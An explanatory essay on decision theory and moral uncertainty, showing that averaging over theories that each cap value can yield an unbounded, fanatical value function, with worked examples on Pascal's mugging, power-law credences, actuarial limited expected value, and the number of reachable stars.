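# Uncertainty about where bounded value saturates, and when it adds up to unbounded value

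## Bounded value, linear value and credence in moral theories

A theory of value ranks possible outcomes from worse to better. On most theories, flourishing lives make an outcome better, but theories differ on how much value very large numbers of them add. On some, a billion flourishing planets are worth a billion times as much as one, and value keeps growing in proportion without limit. On others, value levels off, and past some point another billion planets add almost nothing. Philosophers call a theory bounded if it puts a ceiling on value, and unbounded if it does not.

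Whether value is bounded or unbounded matters mainly when people take risks, because people who hold either view prefer more good to less when outcomes are certain. Someone who thinks value never levels off has reason to risk a very good future for a small chance of an enormous one, while someone who thinks it levels off early has reason to keep what is already good. A person can also be convinced that value has an upper bound without knowing whether it lies at one solar system, one galaxy or somewhere far beyond. Ethics and decision theory address what such a person should choose, and much of the answer is simple mathematics.

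### Reading value off gambles

To call one outcome three times as good as another, one needs a way of measuring. Decision theorists take the measure from gambles. A prospect is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. A value function gives every outcome a number, such that one prospect is better than another exactly when its expected number is higher. (To get the expected number, multiply each outcome's number by its probability and add up the results.)

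In a *Better Futures* essay written with Fin Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) gives a method for assigning numerical values to futures. Extinction has value 0 and a best feasible future has value 1. A future in between has value p if it is exactly as good as a gamble with probability p of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. For example, a future as good as a coin toss between the two has value 0.5. The method works only for theories that rank all prospects completely and consistently, which some moral views do not. The choice of which outcomes get 0 and 1 is arbitrary, much as the zero point and unit are in Celsius and Fahrenheit. This is harmless within one theory but becomes a serious problem when two theories have to share a scale.

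Let x be the amount of good in an outcome, counted in flourishing star systems. An empty future has x = 0, a good future around one star has x = 1, and a good future around every star humanity could reach has x = 10^22, which is MacAskill's figure for the stars in the affectable universe. On the linear view, the value of an outcome is v(x) = x, however large x is. The simplest capped theory has v(x) = x until x reaches a cap c, and v(x) = c from there on.

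We can see how far apart these theories are by comparing their break-even probabilities. A theory's break-even probability is the probability p at which a chance p of x = 10^22, with nothing otherwise, is exactly as good as x = 1 for certain. This means p × v(10^22) = v(1), so p = v(1)/v(10^22).

| Theory | Value of x = 1 | Value of x = 10^22 | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 10^22 | 1 in 10^22 |
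| Cap at 10^20 | 1 | 10^20 | 1 in 10^20 |
| Cap at 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Cap at 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The sharp corner at c is there for convenience, and a smooth curve such as cx/(c + x), which approaches c without reaching it, is also bounded. A bounded value function doesn't have to mean that goodness itself is bounded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, a person could hold that total welfare measures how good an outcome is and still, out of caution about risk, evaluate gambles using some other increasing function of welfare. If the caution is extreme enough, that function is bounded above. The calculations for gambles are the same whether the bound reflects goodness or caution about risk.

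### Why people put a cap on value

The usual argument for a cap starts from discomfort with what the linear view implies about long shots. MacAskill's example is a choice between a guaranteed "common-sense utopia" confined to our solar system and a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and extinction otherwise. Suppose the near-best future is at x = 10^22 and the utopia is at x = 1. On the linear view, the gamble is worth 10^-5 × 10^22, or 10^17 times as much as the utopia, despite a 99.999% chance of extinction. With a cap at c, the gamble is worth at most c/100,000, so the utopia is better whenever c is below 100,000 star systems. The intuition that the utopia is better therefore supports a fairly low cap, since the gamble would still be better with a cap at a million star systems.

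Pascal's mugging is the best-known case of this kind. In *Pascal's Mugging*, Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use magic powers to simulate and kill an enormous number of people. Yudkowsky worried that even if bigger threats are less likely to be true, the stakes can grow much faster than the probability shrinks, because a very short description can specify a very large number.

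In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) turned the threat into an offer. His Pascal values happy days of life linearly and without limit, and the ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him. He thinks there is one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the mugger has magic powers and will keep any promise made that night. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal therefore expects to gain 100 happy days in exchange for the value of one, and he hands over the wallet. The mugger says his powers are finite, so the usual objections to infinite rewards don't help Pascal. If Pascal's value for happy days had levelled off below 10 quadrillion times the value of one day, no promise could have made the trade worthwhile at those odds.

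The mugging also doesn't require magic. *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour, 2021) bases it on realistic credences about how everyday actions might, with minuscule probability, affect humanity's long-term future.

This pattern is called fanaticism, which means preferring an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough good to any modest good for certain. Kosonen (2025), in *Expected Value Fanaticism*, illustrates it with a charity that has a 10^-26 chance of saving 10^27 lives. In expectation it saves ten, so anyone who maximises expected lives saved must prefer it to a charity that saves one person for sure. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call the pattern recklessness. They show that anyone who ranks prospects by expected value is reckless if and only if value is unbounded, so such a person can avoid fanaticism only by capping value.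 To see why, take a sure good worth v and a probability p. If value has no ceiling, some outcome is worth more than v/p, and a chance p of that outcome is worth more than v. If value has a ceiling M, a chance smaller than v/M is never worth taking over the sure good, whatever the prize.

Kosonen notes that capping value does little to address worries about fanaticism if the cap is very high. With a cap of 10^20, the theory still implies that a person should give up one flourishing star system for a 1 in 10^20 chance that all star systems flourish. The theory is not fanatical by the definition, but few people who dislike fanaticism would be happy with it.

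There are other reasons to treat value as bounded. Standard sets of axioms for expected utility typically require bounded utilities, and unbounded value leads to its own paradoxes. For one person's interests, it is also plausible that value levels off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a sure million dollars with a 10^-100 chance of a blank cheque for any finite sum. Taking the million is quite reasonable, and an expected utility maximiser who takes it must have a bounded utility for money.

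### What a cap costs

Beckstead and Thomas describe a sequence of choices that supports both the case for a cap on value and the case against it. A dying person holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999, and then offers further exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

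Each exchange raises the expected number of years almost tenfold, so someone who values years linearly accepts every one and dies the same night. Someone whose value for years levels off at a million accepts six exchanges and stops, with a 99.4% chance of a million happy years.

The seventh exchange, which they turn down, offers ten million years instead of one million but lowers the probability by a tenth of a percent. They would turn it down just as firmly if it offered 10^100 years. This is the main drawback of capping value. Near the cap, further good counts for nothing, or next to nothing, so even the slightest extra risk outweighs any amount of it. For example, if value is capped at 1,000 star systems, a guaranteed 1,000 is better than a 99.9999% chance of every star within reach.

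One might defend this by saying that a million happy years is a great deal to put at risk. Beckstead and Thomas answer with a case where the payoff was unlikely to begin with. Suppose a mechanism has a one-in-ten chance of going off, and saves 1,000 lives if it does. A redesigned version has the same chance of going off, but when it does, it saves 10,000 lives 99 times in 100 and 999 lives the other time. That looks like a clear improvement. A thousand such changes, each multiplying the main payoff by ten and taking one life off the fallback, result in a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 lives, and nothing otherwise. Anyone who accepts each step has to agree that this beats a 10% chance of saving 1,000. Someone who caps the value of lives saved at 1,000 has to refuse the first step, because they value the original mechanism at 100 and the redesigned one at 99.999. But it is hard to believe that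 the first redesign makes things worse.

The appeal to diminishing returns is also weaker in ethics than in personal finance. A second million does less for its owner than the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether saving a third person's life counts for less because two others are already safe, and it is hard to say yes. Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every transitive ranking of prospects is either reckless or open to objections like these. They find both options unpalatable and do not conclude that value is unbounded.

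### Averaging over theories

Given arguments like these, a reasonable person may well be unsure which theory is right. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about basic moral principles rather than about facts such as how many stars are within reach. A morally uncertain person has some credence, a degree of belief between 0 and 1, in each of several theories.

*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker 2024) describes maximising expected choiceworthiness as the most prominent proposal for acting on such credences. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the moral reasons for an option according to a given theory. For each option, one multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total. When the theories are value functions, this amounts to replacing them with a single value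 function, their credence-weighted average, here called the mixture and written V(x).

Take a person with 99% credence in a cap at one star system and 1% credence in the linear view, and suppose that both theories give the first star system the value 1 in a common unit. (That supposition needs a defence of its own.) Then:

V(1) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 1

V(10^22) = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10^22 ≈ 10^20

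The break-even probability is about 1 in 10^20. Under the averaging rule, this person should give up one flourishing star system for that chance of the rest, despite being almost sure that nothing can be better than one. Their confidence in the cap raises the break-even probability only a hundredfold above what it would be on the linear view alone.

The result is general because a positive share of something that grows without limit also grows without limit. Any positive credence in one unbounded theory therefore makes the mixture unbounded, at least if the other theories also count more good as no worse than less. Beckstead and Thomas reach the same conclusion without assuming the averaging rule. They assume that each theory and the uncertain person rank prospects by expected utility, and that the person never goes against a ranking on which all the theories agree. A theorem of the economist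 John Harsanyi then implies that the person's utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions, with every weight positive. Baker treats this as a serious problem for maximising expected choiceworthiness, because capping value prevents fanaticism only if every theory in the calculation has a cap, and Baker doubts that an honestly uncertain person can rule out all the unbounded ones.

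Suppose, though, that someone is certain that value has a cap, and so gives no credence to the linear view, and is unsure only about where the cap lies. Does their mixture have a cap?

V(x) levels off if a person has a finite list of candidate caps. With half their credence on a cap of 10 and half on a cap of 1,000, it stops rising at 505. But it is not obvious why the list should be finite, since a person who does not know where the cap is may be unable to name a number it could not exceed. If the list has no highest cap, each theory on it is still bounded, but whether V(x) levels off depends on how quickly credence falls as the caps get higher.

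Whether a theory has a cap, whether the mixture has a cap, and whether the world is finite are three separate questions. A theory is bounded if there is a number that its value function never exceeds for any x, including amounts of good that physics forbids. The mixture is bounded if V has the same property, which it lacks for the person with 99% credence in a cap at one star system. The size of the world determines only which values of x can occur. If humanity can reach at most 10^22 stars, the linear view is still unbounded, and its break-even probability is still 1 in 10^22. A theory with its cap at 10^30 is bounded, but it agrees with the linear view on every choice about reachable stars. Physical limits are also uncertain. Bostrom's Pascal is almost certain that nobody can hand out a quintillion happy days, but he gives up his wallet because of the 1 in 10^16 chance that he is wrong.

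## How an average of capped theories can have no cap

Someone may be sure that value has a cap but unsure where it lies, so their cap is an uncertain quantity, C. On each theory they take seriously, x star systems have value v(x) = min(x, c), the smaller of x and that theory's cap, c. This assumes that each star system is initially worth one unit of value on every theory. Other ways of matching the theories' units can give very different averages, but this assumption keeps the mathematics simple.

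The person's mixture is the average of min(x, C) over all the places where the cap might be:

V(x) = E[min(x, C)]

### Adding up value one star at a time

Suppose every possible cap is a whole number. The tenth star system then adds 1 if the cap is at least 10 and nothing if it is lower, so on average it adds the person's credence that the cap is at least 10. The average value of ten star systems is the sum of the person's credences that the cap is at least 1, at least 2, and so on up to 10.

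The same reasoning works for caps that are not whole numbers if we cut the good into thin slices. Let S(t), the tail, be the credence that the cap lies above t. A slice of width dt at t adds dt to value if the cap lies above t and nothing otherwise, so it adds S(t) dt on average. Adding up the slices from 0 to x gives:

V(x) = E[min(x, C)] = ∫₀ˣ S(t) dt

To prove this, we can write min(x, c) as the integral from 0 to x of a function of t that equals 1 when t is below c and 0 otherwise. The average of that function over all possible caps is S(t). We can take the average inside the integral because the function is never negative.

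The slope of V at x is therefore S(x). Someone who already has a million star systems should value one more at roughly their credence that the cap is above a million.

The ceiling of V is the whole area under the tail, which equals the expected cap, E[C]. V never exceeds E[C], because min(x, C) never exceeds C. As x grows, V eventually exceeds any number below E[C], because min(x, C) rises to C whatever the cap turns out to be. So V is unbounded exactly when the expected cap is infinite.

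For the person with half their credence on a cap of 10 and half on a cap of 1,000, V has a slope of 1 up to x = 10, 1/2 from there to x = 1,000, and 0 afterwards. V levels off at 10 + 990/2 = 505, which matches the average of the two caps.

### Finite lists and infinite lists

If a person gives credence to only finitely many caps, their expected cap is a weighted average of those caps and cannot be higher than the highest one. The average of the capped theories is therefore also capped, however the person divides their credence among them.

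An infinite list with no highest cap can also have a capped average. Suppose a person has credence 1/2 in a cap of 1, 1/4 in a cap of 2, 1/8 in a cap of 3, and so on. The expected cap is 2, so V never exceeds 2, even though for any number, the person has some credence that the cap is higher.

Now let the caps double at each step. The person has credence 1/2 in a cap of 2, 1/4 in a cap of 4, 1/8 in a cap of 8, and so on.

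| x | Credence that the cap lies above x | V(x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 4 |
| 1,024 | 1/1,024 | 11 |
| 2^m | 1/2^m | m + 1 |

Going from x = 4 to x = 8 adds four star systems, each worth 1/4 on average. Going from 8 to 16 adds eight, each worth 1/8. Every doubling of x adds 1 to V, and x can keep doubling forever. V therefore has no cap, although every theory in the average has one.

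The doubling example uses the same numbers as the St Petersburg game, an old puzzle in decision theory. In Kosonen's version, someone flips a fair coin until it lands heads, and the prize is 2^n happy lives, where n is the number of flips. The expected number of lives is 1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + …, or 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is infinite. The expected cap is the same sum. But in the game, chance determines which outcome occurs, whereas a person can be uncertain about the cap while knowing exactly which outcome will occur. An infinite expected cap also doesn't give any outcome infinite value, because V(x) is never more than x.

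Because V is unbounded, a person who maximises it is fanatical. To prefer a 1 in 1,000 chance of a prize to one flourishing star system for certain, they need the prize to be worth more than 1,000 on V, which takes more than 2^999 (about 5 × 10^300) star systems. On the linear view, more than 1,000 star systems would be enough. The reachable universe has nowhere near 2^999 star systems, so no prize in it would be large enough for a person who maximises V.

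### What the philosophical arguments assume

In the weighted sum that Beckstead and Thomas take from Harsanyi's theorem, α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ, one unbounded theory is enough to make the total unbounded. If every term has a cap, the total can't exceed the sum of those caps, because there are finitely many terms. But a person who gives all their credence to bounded theories can still be reckless, as the doubling example shows. That example works only because it has infinitely many theories.

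*Expected Value Under Normative Uncertainty*, a paper on choosing by expected value when one is unsure how to evaluate options, represents the possible evaluations as a finite set of functions. In some of its examples, the functions differ only in a parameter, such as how much priority to give to people who are worse off. A cap is also a parameter, and someone who thinks it could be any number above 1 already takes infinitely many theories seriously, even if one short formula describes all their credences. Restricting the theories to a finite list guarantees that their average has a cap, even though the restriction looks like a technical convenience.

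On the other hand, the restriction may make no difference to any choice they face. Suppose we end the doubling list at a cap of 2^1000 and give all the leftover credence to that cap. The mixture then has a ceiling of 1,001, but it is identical to the unbounded mixture up to x = 2^1000, which is about 10^301. Two people with these mixtures would therefore agree about every gamble over reachable stars.

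The example also bears on a possible defence of maximising expected choiceworthiness that Baker discusses. Its first premise is that every rational individual has a bounded utility function. Its second is that a moral theory's choiceworthiness function is just the utility function that, on that theory, it is fitting for a person to adopt. It concludes that every moral theory worth including in the calculation is bounded. Baker replies that a person who is honestly uncertain about morality can't be sure of the first premise.

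Even if the defence succeeds and every theory is bounded, their average could still be unbounded. Baker defines a function as bounded if all its values lie between two fixed numbers, but the definition doesn't require those numbers to be the same for every theory, so each theory could have its own cap without all of them sharing one. To rule out an unbounded average, the defence needs a single cap for all the theories, or at least a finite expected cap. Baker does say that the bound would have to be low enough to exclude astronomical stakes, and a single bound that low on every theory would keep the average bounded.

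### How little credence it takes

The average of a person's theories can have no cap even if they are nearly certain that the true cap is low. Suppose they have 99% credence in a cap of 1 and spread the remaining 1% over caps of 2, 4, 8 and so on, in the proportions of the doubling example. Their expected cap is infinite, because 1% of an infinite quantity is still infinite. The average is V(2^m) = 0.99 + 0.01 × (m + 1), which grows without limit as m increases.

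MacAskill makes a similar observation about how much value different uses of resources achieve. If this distribution is fat-tailed, rare uses achieve far more than the rest. Even if someone is only uncertain whether it is fat-tailed, their expected distribution should be fat-tailed.

For the person with 99% credence in a cap of 1, however, the average's lack of a cap has little practical effect. V(10^22) is about 1.73, so all the stars within reach are worth less than twice as much as one star. If the remaining 1% were on the linear view, V(10^22) would be about 10^20. A small credence can make an average unbounded, but how much value the average gives to attainable outcomes depends on which theories receive that credence.

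The result is also sensitive to how fast the caps grow. If the credences stay the same as in the original doubling example, but the caps grow by a factor of 1.9 at each step instead of 2, the expected cap is 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …, which adds up to 19 instead of infinity.

### How fast the tail has to shrink

A simple family of tails makes the dividing line easier to find. Suppose the person is sure that the cap is at least 1, and that above 1 their tail is a power law:

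S(t) = t^(-a) for t above 1

The number a determines how quickly they lose confidence as caps get higher. If a = 1, they think a cap above 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right. If a = 2, they give it one chance in a million, and if a = 1/2, about 3%. The first star system is worth 1, and the integral gives the rest:

V(x) = 1 + ∫₁ˣ t^(-a) dt

| a | V(x) for x above 1 | V(100) | V(10^22) | Ceiling |
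|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 − 1/x | 1.99 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 11 − 10x^(-0.1) | 4.7 | 10.9 | 11 |
| 1 | 1 + ln x | 5.6 | 51.7 | none |
| 1/2 | 2√x − 1 | 19 | 2 × 10^11 | none |

V has a ceiling only when a is above 1, and that ceiling is a/(a − 1). It is 2 when a = 2 and 101 when a = 1.01, and it rises without limit as a approaches 1. The doubling example is at the threshold, a = 1, because its tail falls in steps but always stays between 1/t and 2/t.

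These differences are easy to miss if we ask people only for their best guess about the cap. The median, which the cap is as likely to exceed as not, is about 1.4 when a = 2, exactly 2 when a = 1, and 4 when a = 1/2. Three people with these credences would all say that the cap is probably a handful of star systems. Yet the first would value the reachable universe at 2, the second at 52, and the third at 200 billion, because the average depends heavily on how likely they think caps far above their best guess are.

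A tail is heavy, as the term is used here, if it shrinks so slowly that the expected cap is infinite. Within the power-law family, a tail is heavy if a is 1 or less. In general, V has a ceiling exactly when the total area under the tail is finite. A tail can shrink faster than 1/t and still have infinite area. For example, if a tail eventually falls like 1/(t ln t), V grows without limit, roughly as ln(ln x). This growth is so slow that ln(ln x) is only 3.9 at x = 10^22.

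The slope of an unbounded average of capped theories at x is S(x), which must fall towards zero because the person is sure that there is a cap somewhere. Value therefore grows ever more slowly, but without limit. (With 1% credence in the linear view, the slope can never fall below 1%.) MacAskill sets aside individual theories with this shape because they combine the drawbacks of bounded and unbounded views. They are fanatical, as all unbounded theories are. Like bounded theories, they also violate separability, the principle that each part of the world contributes to overall value independently of the rest. A person who finds every theory of this kind implausible can still end up acting on one by averaging theories that all have caps.

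### The same calculation in insurance

Actuaries use the same function to price insurance. O'Reilly's *Policy limits*, a section of the actuarial textbook *Loss Models*, explains that a policy with a limit u covers losses below u in full and pays u for anything larger, so the insurer pays min(X, u) on a loss X. The expected payment, E[min(X, u)], is called the limited expected value of the loss, and actuaries write it as E[X ∧ u].

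The mixture has the same structure, with the uncertain cap in place of the uncertain loss and the amount of good x in place of the policy limit. If the loss has the same probabilities as the cap, V(x) is the insurer's expected payout on a policy with limit x. Raising the limit by a dollar raises the expected payout by about a dollar times the probability that the loss exceeds the limit, just as one more star system raises V by the credence that the cap lies above x.

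The power-law formulas appear under the single-parameter Pareto distribution in the Society of Actuaries' *Tables for Exam FAM* (2024), a formula sheet for one of its exams. With the scale θ set to 1, the distribution's tail is t^(-α), and its limited expected value is 2 − 1/x for α = 2, 1 + ln x for α = 1 and 2√x − 1 for α = 1/2. The sheet gives a mean only for α above 1, the same condition under which V has a ceiling.

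An example from the textbook illustrates what happens at the threshold. It puts a limit of 3,000 on a loss whose chance of exceeding t is (2,000/(t + 2,000))³. By SOA's formula, the insurer expects to pay 840, and removing the limit would raise that by only 160, to 1,000. If the exponent is 1 instead of 3, huge losses are much more likely. The expected payment is then 1,833 with a limit of 3,000, about 14,600 with a limit of 3 million, and about 28,400 with a limit of 3 billion. Each further thousandfold increase in the limit adds about 13,800. An insurer could price a policy with any limit, but no finite premium would cover the expected cost of a policy without one, even though every possible loss is finite.

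The textbook's rule for inflation is that if all losses grow by a factor k, the expected payment under a limit u becomes k × E[min(X, u/k)]. Similarly, if someone decides that all their candidate caps should be k times higher, their new mixture is k × V(x/k), which has a ceiling exactly when V does. Raising or lowering every cap by the same factor, even a factor of a trillion, therefore can't create or remove a ceiling.

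If the logarithm of the cap follows a bell curve, the cap has a lognormal distribution, and its mean is finite however wide the curve is. The log-t distribution replaces the bell curve with a t distribution, which has a heavier tail. According to SOA, the log-t distribution has no positive moments, so a person with log-t credences would have an infinite expected cap. Two people could both describe themselves as unsure of the cap's order of magnitude, but only the one with lognormal credences would have a bounded average.

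Because the slope of V is the tail, we can also start with a value function and find credences about the cap that produce it. For example, V(x) = ln(1 + x) has slope 1/(1 + x), so it is the mixture for someone whose credence that the cap lies above t is 1/(1 + t). Suppose a second person is certain of a single theory, on which value grows as ln(1 + x) without limit. The two would make the same choice in every gamble over x, even though the first is certain that value has a cap. The same construction works for any smooth curve that starts at zero and whose slope falls steadily from 1 towards zero.

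### Theories that level off gradually

The sharp corner at the cap makes no difference to whether the average has a ceiling. The result is the same if value levels off gradually, as most people who believe in a cap probably think it does.

Suppose each theory has the form u(x) = c × f(x/c), where f is a fixed curve. It starts at zero with a slope of 1, never falls, gets no steeper as it goes along (in other words, it is concave), and approaches a ceiling of 1. Each theory then starts with a slope of 1 and has its ceiling at c. For every x,

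f(1) × min(x, c) ≤ u(x) ≤ min(x, c)

The upper limit holds because a concave curve never rises above its starting tangent, so u(x) ≤ x, and because u never exceeds its ceiling c. The lower limit holds for x below c because a concave curve lies on or above the straight line between any two of its points, and the line from the origin to the curve's point at x = c has height f(1) × x. Beyond x = c the curve never falls, so it stays at or above its height at c, which is f(1) × c.

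Now average over all the possible caps. If U is the mixture of the gradual theories and V is the mixture of the sharp ones, then

f(1) × V(x) ≤ U(x) ≤ V(x)

Since f(1) is a fixed positive number, the two mixtures are either both bounded or both unbounded. If they are bounded, they have the same ceiling, because each gradual theory approaches its own cap c and so the average approaches the expected cap.

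For the smooth curve cx/(c + x), f(1) is 1/2, so rounding off the corner can reduce the average by at most half. For the exponential curve c(1 − e^(-x/c)), f(1) is about 0.63, so the reduction is at most about 37%. With cx/(c + x) in the doubling example, U(2^m) is about m − 1/2 for large m, compared with m + 1 for the sharp theories. At x = 2^73, close to the number of reachable stars, the two averages are about 72.5 and 74, and from then on each rises by about 1 with every doubling of x.

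## How closely the average resembles a linear view

An average with no ceiling can be far from linear. In the doubling example, V has no ceiling, but all 10^22 reachable stars are worth only about 74 times as much as one star, compared with 10^22 times as much on the linear view. An average can also have a ceiling and still be almost linear far beyond anything humanity could reach. To predict what a person will choose, we therefore need to know the shape of V over the amounts of good their choices could produce, not just whether V has a ceiling.

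### Falling behind in the end

V(x)/x is the average value of a star system when there are x of them. On the linear view, it is 1 for every x. For someone who is unsure about the cap, V(x)/x falls as x grows and tends to q, their credence that there is no cap.

To prove this, we can count the linear view as a theory whose cap lies above every number. S(t) then never falls below q, so V(x) is at least qx. Now choose any small positive number ε. The credence in finite caps above t shrinks to zero as t grows, so there is some T beyond which S(t) is less than q + ε. The first T star systems add at most T to V, and each one after that adds less than q + ε. For x above T, this gives:

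q ≤ V(x)/x ≤ T/x + q + ε

As x grows, T/x tends to 0, and ε can be as small as we like, so V(x)/x tends to q. For the person with 99% credence in a cap at one star system and 1% in the linear view, the limit is 0.01.

Someone who is certain that value has some cap has q = 0, so their average eventually falls below every linear view, even one on which each star system is worth only a billionth of a unit. In the doubling example, that line overtakes V at about 36 billion star systems. A heavier tail delays the crossing, but only credence in the linear view itself can prevent it. Whether anyone should set that credence to exactly zero is a separate question.

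### How much is within reach

The crossing may come too late to affect any choice. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates how much of the universe humanity could ever affect. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light that leaves Earth today will never reach galaxies that are now more than 16.5 billion light years away. Ord estimates that the region within that distance holds about 20 billion galaxies and between 10^21 and 10^23 stars. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues estimate in *A Map of the Universe* that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10^21 stars. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) uses a figure of roughly 10^22 accessible star systems.

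These upper limits assume travel at the speed of light. The reachable volume grows with the cube of the distance, so a civilisation whose spacecraft averaged a tenth of that speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter, or about 10^19 stars. Delay has a much smaller effect. Ord calculates that waiting ten million years would put only about 0.2% of the reachable galaxies out of range, and waiting a billion years about 20%.

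The same stars might also support far more good than their light alone could. Less than 0.1% of the mass of stars will ever leave them as starlight, while dropping matter into a black hole could release 5.7% of its mass as light. Ord adds that erasing a bit of information takes less energy when the surroundings are colder, so in 500 billion years a civilisation might be able to do a trillion times as much computation with the same energy as it could today. This is an upper bound, since the hardware may stop working long before its surroundings get that cold. But if the good in the future depends on computation, the reachable amount of good could be equivalent to that of 10^34 star systems at today's efficiency.

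This also assumes the standard model of cosmology, and Ord warns that the limits might not hold if the universe's expansion is not accelerating. The value x = 10^22 is a reasonable working figure, but it could be wrong by many orders of magnitude in either direction.

### One star for a chance of all of them

The table below compares the averages from the last section at x = 10^22. Each average values the first star system at 1, so the break-even probability is 1/V(10^22).

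| Credences about the cap | Ceiling of V | Credence in a cap above 10^22 | V(10^22) | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain of the linear view | none | 1 | 10^22 | 10^-22 |
| Power law, a = 1/2 | none | 10^-11 | 2 × 10^11 | 5 × 10^-12 |
| Power law, a = 1 | none | 10^-22 | 51.7 | 1.9% |
| Doubling caps | none | about 10^-22 | 74.1 | 1.4% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 2 | 10^-44 | just under 2 | 50% |

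The first four averages are unbounded, but their break-even probabilities differ by a factor of more than 10^20. A person with a = 1 is fanatical by the definition, but they would refuse to risk one flourishing star system for a 1% chance of every star within reach, which few people would call reckless.

Their caution also hardly depends on the size of the reachable universe. Their break-even probability is 2.2% if only 10^19 stars are within reach, and 1.3% if the reachable good is worth 10^34 star systems. On the linear view, the same change lowers the break-even probability from 10^-19 to 10^-34.

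Now take someone who doesn't know even the order of magnitude of the cap. They spread their credence evenly over the orders of magnitude from 1 to 10^40, so they find a cap between 10 and 100 exactly as likely as one between 10^30 and 10^31. Their tail is S(t) = 1 − log₁₀(t)/40 for t between 1 and 10^40, and integrating it gives, over the same range:

V(x) = x(1 − log₁₀(x)/40) + (x − 1)/(40 ln 10)

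This average is bounded, since no cap is above 10^40. The ceiling of V is the expected cap, about 1.1 × 10^38. But S(10^22) is 0.45 and V(10^22) is about 4.6 × 10^21, so the break-even probability is about 2.2 × 10^-22, only about twice the linear figure.

So a person whose average has a ceiling behaves almost exactly like someone who is certain of the linear view, while the person with a = 1, whose average has no ceiling, demands odds about 10^20 times better. The unbounded average becomes larger than the bounded one only once x has more than 10^37 digits.

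This takes surprisingly little confidence in high caps. The person's median cap is 10^20, and they think it more likely than not that value levels off within the reachable universe. They should still give up a flourishing star system for a 1 in 10^21 chance of all the others.

To see why, we can split V into the part that comes from theories whose cap is within reach and the part that comes from the rest. Writing X for the reachable amount of good:

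V(X) = (average of C, counting caps above X as zero) + X × S(X)

In this example, the first part is about 0.011X and the second is 0.45X. Nearly 98% of the value of the reachable universe comes from theories with caps beyond it, and those theories match the linear view for any choice about reachable stars. As long as the first star system is worth 1, V(X) is therefore at least X × S(X), and the break-even probability is at most 1/(X × S(X)). This probability is at most 10^-20 for someone with 1% credence in caps beyond the reachable universe, and at most 10^-16 for someone with one-in-a-million credence.

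Up to X, V depends on the total credence in caps above X, but not on how that credence is distributed. A person could put it all on a cap of 10^23, spread it over a list of caps whose average is infinite, or give it to the linear view, and V would be the same up to X. The distribution above X determines whether V has a ceiling, but it doesn't affect choices about reachable stars.

High caps that are within reach can also make the break-even probability tiny. Suppose the person who spreads credence evenly over orders of magnitude stops at 10^22 instead of 10^40. They then have no credence in caps beyond reach, but their break-even probability is still only 5 × 10^-21. If they stop at 10^10, it is about 2 × 10^-9. It rises to 0.7% only if they stop at around 1,000.

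### The local growth rate

The break-even probability compares one star with all of them, so it can miss differences in how people value the amounts in between. Suppose one person is certain of a cap at 10^20, and another has 99% credence in a cap at 1 and 1% in the linear view. Both have a break-even probability of about 1 in 10^20. Now suppose each already has half of the reachable stars and could gamble them for a chance at all of them. The first person has nothing to gain and should refuse if there is any risk. The second should accept any chance better than 50%, as someone certain of the linear view would.

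What separates these two people is how V grows near the top of the range. The local growth rate at x is the percentage by which V rises when x rises by 1%. Adding 1% to x adds x/100 star systems, each worth about S(x), so the local growth rate is:

g(x) = x × S(x)/V(x)

The quantity g is also the share of V(x) that comes from theories whose caps lie above x. It equals 1 on the linear view and can't exceed 1 on any average of capped theories, because the slope of V at x is never steeper than its average slope up to x. If g stays roughly constant over some range, V grows like x^g there, so doubling the amount of good multiplies its value by about 2^g.

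The next table gives the growth rate at x = 10^22. Its last column gives the probability at which a gamble that yields either all the reachable stars or nothing is exactly as good as getting half of them for certain.

| Credences about the cap | g(10^22) | Chance of all that equals half for certain |
|---|---|---|
| Certain of the linear view | 1 | 50% |
| Even over magnitudes, 1 to 10^40 | 0.98 | 51% |
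| Tail of 1/ln t | 0.98 | 51% |
| Power law, a = 1/2 | 0.50 | 71% |
| Power law, a = 1 | 0.019 | 99% |
| Doubling caps | 0.014 | 99% |
| Power law, a = 2 | 5 × 10^-23 | almost exactly 100% |

For a power law with a below 1, the growth rate tends to 1 − a, so V becomes more like the linear view as a gets closer to zero. When a = 1, the growth rate is 1/(1 + ln x), which falls slowly towards zero. When a is above 1, the growth rate falls quickly.

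Tails that shrink more slowly than any power law come closest to linear growth. Suppose S(t) is 1 up to t = e (about 2.7) and 1/ln t from there on. This tail falls only from 2.07% to 1.97% between 10^21 and 10^22, and nine-tenths of the 10^22 stars lie in that interval. The average slope up to 10^22 is therefore very close to the slope at 10^22, which means the growth rate is near 1.

As x increases, the growth rate for this tail gets as close to 1 as we like. To see this, let y = x/(ln x)². The first y star systems add at most y to V, and each of the others adds at most S(y), so V(x) ≤ y + x × S(y). Dividing both sides by x × S(x) gives:

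1/g(x) ≤ 1/ln x + ln x/(ln x − 2 ln(ln x))

The right-hand side tends to 1, and g can't exceed 1, so g tends to 1 as well.

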